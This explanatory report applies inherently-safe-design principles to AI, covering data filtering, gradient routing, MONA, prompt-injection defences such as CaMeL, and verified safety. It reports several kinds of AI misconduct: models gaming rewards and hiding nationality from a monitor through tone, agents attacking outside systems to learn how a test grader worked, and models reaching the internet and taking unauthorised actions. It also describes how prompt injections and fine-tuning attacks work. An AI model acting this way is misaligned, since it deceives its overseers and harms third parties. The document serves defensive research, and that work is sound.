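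Testers can also vary the test without warning. The passenger's-side crash tests and the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars each revealed something that the standard test could not. A variation works best the first time, because manufacturers will soon design for it too. This does no harm if the variation resembles real use, since the product then has to be safe in more situations.

### What the assessment changed

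Rae and Alexander end by asking how often safety work leads to a significant change in a design or in how people operate a system. Few organisations could answer, but a project can record, for each analysis, what the team believed beforehand, what they found, and what they changed in the design as a result.

If the last column is blank, the work may still have been useful, because a good design may need few changes. A dozen analyses in a row that changed nothing are more worrying, especially on a new kind of system. A reviewer should also look at what the changes were, because a count would be easy to inflate with trivial ones.

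Comparing successive versions of an assessment can reveal concerns that were dropped. In 2009, officials planning an Australian government programme to insulate homes discussed training and workplace safety, but the final risk register included neither. Four young installers who lacked proper training and supervision died during the programme.

At the invented plant, a reviewer would find two versions of the risk calculation but only one set of drawings. One version gives 6 releases per million years and the other gives 0.75. The consultant should be able to say what new evidence became available between the two versions, and whether any of it would have raised the estimate.

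## Removing hazards from an AI model during training

In the hypothetical tank example, the consultant revised the figures, but all 40 tonnes stayed in the tank. An AI developer can similarly leave a hazard in place by building a model that contains dangerous information and then training it not to reveal that information.

A language model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers run a vast amount of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. The model picks up facts and skills from this text. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score, or reward, more likely. This is when they teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping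 capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that later training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has produced it. Users can often get round a refusal by rewording the request, and anyone who has the parameters can train the refusal away. Because the dangerous abilities remain in the model, refusal training is closer to a safeguard than to hazard removal.

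In 2008 the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson grouped engineering safety measures under four principles: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. Kush Varshney and Homa Alemzadeh applied these principles to machine learning in 2017, before today's language models existed. They took inherently safe design to mean using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs with no causal link to the outcome. Nobody can yet interpret a large language model well enough for that, so researchers have more recently tried to remove other hazards, such as dangerous knowledge or the incentive to cheat.

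### Leaving dangerous text out

A model cannot recall a fact that was not in its training data and that it cannot work out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well filtering the pretraining text could keep a model from learning certain biology, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the topic. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. This stage clears more than 90% of documents with little computation. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to drop. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

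O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For most of the text, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through.

The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version that never presents the answers side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated subjects.

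The most important result is the filtered models' resistance to tampering. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on text of their choice. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the biology that had been filtered out for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best existing safeguards.

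One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a dangerous topic. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company could therefore disable the safeguard unknowingly just by fine-tuning such a model on its own documents. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning did not give the filtered models the biology knowledge they lacked.

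Filtering sets a less definite limit than a smaller tank does, because an attacker can train the knowledge back into the model. The 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run them could run more. They suspect that good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the stand-in documents and test questions cost their makers more than $200,000. Nobody has yet measured how much effort a real attack would take.

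A simpler attack is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each one with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so a model with a search tool could presumably find and use what its developer had left out. Circuit breaking helped against this attack, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that a model's properties cannot establish safety on their own. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with a search tool could look the information up directly, so the model might add little.

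Researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, but this failed. Training on the false documents often improved its scores on the dangerous topic, perhaps because the documents made it better at guessing.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering training data by whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from the occasional quotation.

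Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about one-thirtieth of the normal amount to match document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth to match token filtering. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

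Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

The effect of filtering on much larger models is less clear. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the small amount of hazardous data that a filter misses could matter more. Models of 1.8 billion parameters are too small to show which effect would be stronger in much larger ones.

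### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach trains the model on the dangerous text but controls which part of the model stores the knowledge. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which is used to adjust every parameter to reduce the model's errors. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed masking the gradient so that text on a chosen topic changes only a chosen part of the model, which developers can then delete.

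Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts the model uses to predict it | Parts that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the dangerous topic | All | Only the removable part |
| Clearly harmless | All except the removable part | Only the permanent part |
| Uncertain | All | All |

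The model learns from the clearly harmless text to work without the removable part. At the end of training, developers set every parameter in that part to zero.

The last row shows the method's main advantage over filtering. A filter must keep or drop a doubtful document, and wrongly keeping it teaches the model something dangerous. With this method, once the removable part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the dangerous topic mostly changes that part too.

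Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish from the model. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the permanent part of the model, compared with all of it if a filter had been used instead.

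In a more realistic test, researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it on biology until it caught up with an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained on data with biology and three related subjects filtered out. A model that had unlearned biology after training caught up in 50 steps. The method therefore resists tampering about as well as strict filtering does. The method also made training about 5% to 6% less efficient.

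Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their model has a core and a set of small modules. The output of the layer is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input, E₁ is the core, and the other Es are modules for subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Each m is a switch, set to 1 or 0. One training run produces a model for every combination of switches, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

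In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering. But the tampering test was mild. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on about half a million tokens per subject, compared with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing ability.

Whether switching off a module counts as removing a hazard depends on where the module is. If a developer deletes a virology module before publishing the model, the published copies lack the knowledge stored in it. If the developer keeps the module on its servers and switches it on for approved users, the switch is a safeguard, because the knowledge is still there and a thief who copied the whole model would get it.

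Researchers have begun to apply these methods to other model designs and to behaviour. Shilov and colleagues had not tested mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes moving hazardous knowledge into experts that can be removed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a removable add-on for a pretrained model. The add-on is meant to absorb unintended behaviour during reinforcement learning, even when the monitor that labels the behaviour has systematic blind spots. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters.

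### Rewarding one step at a time

Some hazards come from what developers reward. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. It is hardest to spot when it takes several steps, because an early step can look harmless and still make a later reward easier to get.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step t that leads to the largest value of

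rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with the reward for the current step alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The new reward has two parts:

rᴵₜ + rᴬₜ

During training, the AI model receives two signals for each step: the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later on, which the overseer must make without seeing what the step leads to.

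Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. With invented numbers, correct tests earn 0.9 whether they are easy or thorough, and the program then earns 1.0 against easy tests but 0.6 against thorough ones. If γ is 1, ordinary training credits easy tests with 1.9 and thorough tests with 1.5, which pushes the model towards easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the model has no reason to prefer easy tests. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, the model has a reason to prefer thorough ones.

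Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

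In their second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

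The monitor may not have taught the first model to hide what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

A third experiment used a simple simulated grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and score twice, while the MONA agent did not.

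MONA resembles inherently safer design because it removes an incentive instead of adding a monitor to catch the resulting behaviour. It also works against schemes that the overseer would not recognise. However, the overseer's approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a frozen copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals came back.

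MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering the user or writing a program that simply contains the expected answers. It also keeps the model from learning some good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

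For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, whose risks they considered limited. That advice may need revisiting. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked another company's systems. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automated grader worked and make their results look legitimate.

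### Building a predictor without goals

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true, without any preference about what effects its estimates have. They suspect that models acquire unwanted goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by earning rewards for the effects of their answers.

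The first step is to prepare the training data. An ordinary model trained on a company's statement that its product is safe learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI would instead receive a record that the company made the claim on a certain date, and its predictor would separately assign a probability to the product being safe. Only measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

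Training would then use a fixed set of data to push the predictor's answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining a starting set of beliefs with the evidence. Developers could not reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, according to what its answers cause in the world. It could still predict those effects, just as a forecaster can estimate how a warning would change people's behaviour without gaining anything if they obey it.

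Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

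The proof is only a few lines long, so the conclusion depends on whether C and R are really small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

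This resembles the analysts' assumption that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. A predictor that had learned a single false rule, such as "gradual persuasion is harmless", might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure only gives a sense of scale and that their theorem does not assume independence. They also require training to cover questions about harm, which should correct such a rule, and they exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. But they concede that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. A search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

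The proposal is so far theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what the data preparation must achieve but give no finished method, and they leave experiments to future work. They suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model this way could provide some early evidence, although the full design calls for training a model from scratch.

A predictor cannot do much by itself, so Lu and Bengio describe it as part of a larger system. If an AI agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software then allows the patch, blocks it or refers it to a person. In this role the predictor is a safeguard against an agent that may still have goals of its own, so the system's safety depends on how reliably the agent's proposals are checked.

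### Useful knowledge that is also dangerous

Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. Roland and colleagues note that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to make biological weapons. Hendershot described the same difficulty with gasoline.

Finer methods reduce the loss of related knowledge but do not eliminate it. In the Wikipedia experiment, a filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology made the model noticeably worse at those related subjects. Removing only the biology articles still did some damage, though less, presumably because biology helps in understanding medicine. The model with a removable part did better at the related subjects than the model trained with the broader filter, and it had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model.

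Roland and colleagues also propose giving the dangerous modules only to people with a legitimate need. This may be the best available compromise for virology, but it brings back the problems of safeguards, since somebody must decide whom to trust and keep everyone else out.

These experiments also used stand-ins such as Spanish, general medicine and Lisp, a programming language. A skill like finding flaws in software may be harder to separate, because good programmers need that skill to fix the flaws.

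### Abilities that nobody planned

Developers can filter out a subject only if they think of it beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text or trying to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. An ability that a model learns by combining information from millions of ordinary documents would presumably be just as hard to filter out.

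MONA and the Scientist AI rely less on foresight. MONA removes the reward for multi-step schemes, including those nobody has imagined. But it affects only the incentives in reinforcement learning, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might pursue such schemes because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. Developers therefore still need evaluations to look for unexpected abilities, and limits on tools and permissions in case the evaluations miss some.

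### The cost of being less capable

A developer that removes abilities may lose customers to one that does not, but this is a weak objection to filtering. Filtering used less than 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' computing power, and they note that several leading developers already say they filter for harmful content, although none has published precise details. An efficiency loss of 5% or 6% is harder to accept when training runs are very expensive, but it is still modest.

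The objection is stronger where customers are paying for the hazard itself. Companies want agents that pursue a goal over many steps and find unexpected solutions, and MONA restrains that kind of behaviour. Bengio and colleagues argue that their predictor could in principle match ordinary language models, but have not verified this. A developer comparing the options might well keep its existing method, as Bayer did.

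Some of the apparent loss may not be real, however. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment, the model with ordinary training earned more reward but wrote worse programs, so a company that compared the two models by reward alone would have chosen the wrong one.

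## Limiting what an AI system can do by its structure

A language model only produces text, so it can send an email or delete a file only if ordinary software around it carries out the instructions in that text. Developers call a model with such software an agent. They choose which data the agent can read, which tools it can call (programs that send email, for example) and which networks it can reach. These choices matter most for abilities that nobody planned, because they limit what the agent can do regardless of its model's abilities.

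At the invented plant, the AI model that orders deliveries would receive stock figures over a one-way link, so it could not reach the automatic shut-off. If engineers instead give the model an account on the plant's main computer and forbid it to touch the shut-off, the hazard remains and the rule is a safeguard. Removing a tool the model does not need is therefore more like fitting a smaller tank than adding an alarm.

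### Instructions hidden in the data

The ordering agent might also have to read messages from suppliers, and anyone can send it a message. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them. For example, the attacker might add a line to the bottom of a price list telling the agent to cancel every order.

This can work because the model receives the user's request and the supplier's message as a single stream of text, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The model has to work out which parts are instructions. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr says models have improved at this but are "still very, very far from being reliable".

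Developers can add a filter that tries to recognise hidden instructions. If it catches 99% of them, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through, and real attackers also learn from their failures. Developers can also train the model to resist hidden instructions, but the results may not carry over to new situations. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this way. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on an established benchmark and 9.0% on a new one with more open-ended tasks.

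The alternative is to design the agent so that its safety does not depend on anyone recognising the attack. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action that could do harm.

### CaMeL, step by step

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) developed the idea into a system called CaMeL.

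In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have edited. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it.
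2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It finds the notes and stores their text out of the privileged model's sight.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It has no tools, so it can return a wrong answer but cannot send anything.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, such as a rule that a document may go only to people allowed to read it. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

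If the attacker hides an instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. But a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and Willison's original design would then send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies to prevent this.

CaMeL combines both kinds of protection. Keeping the notes away from the privileged model removes one way for an attacker to choose the agent's actions. The policy check is an active safeguard that works only if somebody has written the right policy. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users must write and maintain these policies, and that people who have to approve many actions may stop paying attention.

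The design also treats the user's request and the privileged model as trusted. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, or the model has learned an unwanted goal in training, the interpreter will run the resulting program as long as it breaks no policy.

### Fewer attacks and fewer finished tasks

Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Testers can plant hidden instructions in the data the agent reads. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

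Later tests support the security result but often found a much larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL and reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs of banking tasks with its policies switched on.

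The comparisons may be somewhat unfair, because all three works present competing systems and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it. Part of the loss comes from the policies themselves, which *The LLMbda Calculus* concludes are strict enough to make many tasks impossible.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models with CaMeL's policies switched off, so that only the separation between planning and reading protected the agents. They divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and made 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

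The models behind that average differed widely. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against the newer GPT-5.5. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 949 attempts suggest a rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large test of leading models, attacks that adapted to their targets succeeded at least some of the time against every model. A test in which no attacks succeed is stronger evidence of security for CaMeL than for an undefended model, because CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect untried attacks to fail too.

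A perfect security score can also come from an agent that does very little. One of AgentDojo's own defences has the model choose the tools it needs before it starts and disables all the others. *The Same Zero* (2026) found that none of 576 attacks on banking tasks got past this defence, but the agent completed only 25% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% without it.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. On a different set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. CaMeL requires a model to write a complete plan in advance, which is hard, and stronger models are better at it.

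Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual benchmark comparison is unfair to structural defences because it lets an undefended agent act freely, while companies often require a person to approve each important action. An agent with structural protection needs approval only for actions that break a policy. In their tests, even a basic system of this kind cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. This is a benefit if the alternative is approving every important action, because people who see fewer requests are more likely to read them.

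### Six ways to build an agent

CaMeL is one version of a more general pattern. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, each of which makes the agent less flexible in a different way:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
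| Plan then execute | The model lists its actions before reading untrusted data | Choosing its next action in light of what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that cannot be divided up by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text without tools | Plans that depend on what the text says |
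| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program did not provide for |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that could have improved the reply |

The ordering agent at the invented plant could use an action selector with three choices: order 20 tonnes, order nothing or ask a person. If the agent also had to compare suppliers, a separate model could read each price list, and the software could accept only a number from that model. A dishonest supplier could still give a false price, as it could if no AI were involved.

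Most of the patterns still let an attacker interfere with permitted actions. If an assistant plans to read the user's calendar and email the day's schedule to a manager, a hidden instruction in the calendar cannot add a second email, but it can change the text of the first. A short list of tools is safe only if the tools are harmless in combination, since an assistant that may only find and move files could still move private files to a public network drive.

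Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for particular jobs instead. This is easier for a plant that only needs to order one liquid than for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant.

### When agents talk to each other or use a screen

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. All three ran CaMeL. When the researchers hid an instruction in the database, the first two agents correctly treated it as data. But the coordinating agent included the data in its request to the third agent, which treated everything in the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants'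 details to an outsider.

Each agent had worked as designed, as the parts of the Mars Polar Lander had. To fix the problem, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents separate channels for instructions and data, and made the interpreter reject any instruction containing data from a tool. After this change, no attack in their test succeeded. The change also reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

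Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before deciding on each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering everything that might appear. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for an AgentDojo task. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

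Attackers could not add new actions to these plans, but they could mislead the model that reads the screen. A fake pop-up could make the agent follow a branch that the planner had written for a real one. Policies are little help because a click, unlike sending an email, has no fixed meaning and might close a window or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues tried having a second model check the first, but this again relies on recognising attacks, and attackers can learn to fool both models.

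### Guaranteed safe AI

CaMeL's guarantees cover the steps an agent takes, but not their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious kind of guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a comparable quantitative assurance, that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate.

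Take the invented plant's ordering agent. Let S be the stock in the tank, D the total of all deliveries on their way and q the size of a new order, all in tonnes. The world model states that deliveries add to the stock and that the reactor only takes liquid out. The specification is that the stock must never exceed 40 tonnes. The verifier approves an order only if

S + D + q ≤ 40

The stock can never rise above S + D + q, so no approved order can break the specification, however the AI model chose it. With 15 tonnes in the tank and 20 on the way, the verifier would reject an order for another 20. The rule ignores what the reactor will use before the truck arrives, so it is stricter than necessary. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends erring in this direction where feasible.

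The proof is reliable only to the extent that the world model is accurate. Suppose the plant again switches to a supplier whose liquid is 10% less dense. A full tank now holds only 36 tonnes, so an order that takes the total to 40 could make it overflow. The verifier's arithmetic would be correct, but it would use the old density. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for several world models, so a developer could require the proof to hold for a range of densities, but this helps only if somebody realises that density matters.

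A specification can also be wrong. This one doesn't cover burst hoses, and the agent could satisfy it by never ordering anything. The reactor would then run out of liquid and need a risky shutdown and restart.

There has been some progress in narrow settings. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to CaMeL that runs before the agent calls any tool. The software maps every path the privileged model's program could take, then uses an existing verification tool to check those paths against a set of rules. A rule might require the agent to get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the verification tool returns that path, and the model can revise its plan.

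CaMeLoT has all three parts of guaranteed safe AI on a small scale. The map is fairly trustworthy because the software derives it from the program, but it describes only the order of the agent's actions and where its data came from. It can be used to verify that the agent will ask for approval before cutting off the computer, but not that cutting it off is a good idea.

Guarantees about the outside world are much less advanced. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) found few formal guarantees of safety properties for the most advanced AI systems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still uses the word "vision" for world models that an AI system learns and a verifier can check, though it cites early results, including methods for measuring how much a learned model simplifies reality.

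A learned world model that predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. In the review *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) points out that errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model could be right almost all the time but wrong about the rare event that the specification was meant to prevent. For now, the approach is most convincing where people can write down both the rules and the relevant facts about the surroundings, as they can for a tank.

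### A network connection left open by mistake

The simplest structural limit is to keep an agent off the internet. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

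According to Lu and Bengio, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the error to an environment run by another company. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

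Telling a model that it has no internet access does not disconnect it. A setting that blocks the connection does, but only while the setting is correct, so it is a safeguard rather than a structural limit. If the machines have no link to an outside network, a wrong setting cannot connect them, because somebody would have to install a link. When the connection was open, in Lu and Bengio's account, the outcome depended on the models' own judgement. One older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped.

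Reviewing the records afterwards is a poor substitute for removing the connection. The law firm Lowenstein notes that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six affected. Someone reading a random sample of 5,000 would have had about an 80% chance of missing all six.

Testing without an internet connection is inconvenient because test machines often need extra software, which staff would have to copy in beforehand. Some tests also require internet access. Anthropic contrasts its own incidents with one at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access and it took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Checking the settings would not have prevented this, because they were what the testers intended. To prevent it, the testers would have had to reconsider whether the model needed the real internet, much as Kletz asked whether a plant needed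 so much cyclohexane.

### Safe but useless

Adler and Klaes (2022) raise a general objection to this approach in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the ExamAI project on auditing AI. They consider inherently safe design reasonable for autonomous machines as long as it does not limit their usefulness too much, but say that it "very often" does.

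They give the example of a robot that works beside people. If its gripper can move only slowly and weakly, it is less likely to hurt anyone, but it also gets less done. They make a similar point about emergency stops, which they class as a protective measure. A mobile robot that stops whenever something gets in its way may be safe in a busy yard, but it may also spend most of the day standing still. Stopping can even be dangerous, for example in the middle of a road.

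Adler and Klaes suggest that a robot could instead slow down only when a person is near. This would recover much of the lost performance, but safety would then depend on detecting the person, which a robot with a weak gripper does not need to do. They put the error rate of AI models on common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, though models have improved since 2022. For the most critical safety functions, standards require a failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

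Software agents face the same choice. Suppose a user asks an assistant to do the ten jobs listed in an email. The assistant has to take its actions from the email, which CaMeL's fixed plan prevents. Kolluri and colleagues propose a compromise. The user reads the email and vouches for it once, and the agent then does all ten jobs without asking again. Their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system with similar protection. The compromise allows this kind of task but brings back a procedural safeguard, because the user has to notice if one of the ten jobs came from an attacker.

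## Assessing a finished AI model

Developers learn what a model can do mostly by testing it after training, which helps them set an agent's permissions more sensibly. They publish many of the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a useful example because OpenAI found a serious hazard during testing and still released the model, on 3 September, with extra safeguards.

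### Scores and thresholds

OpenAI rates its models in three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model rated High could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a model rated Critical could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

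Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI uses questions about laboratory work as a stand-in and sets its thresholds by how well human experts do:

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
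| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

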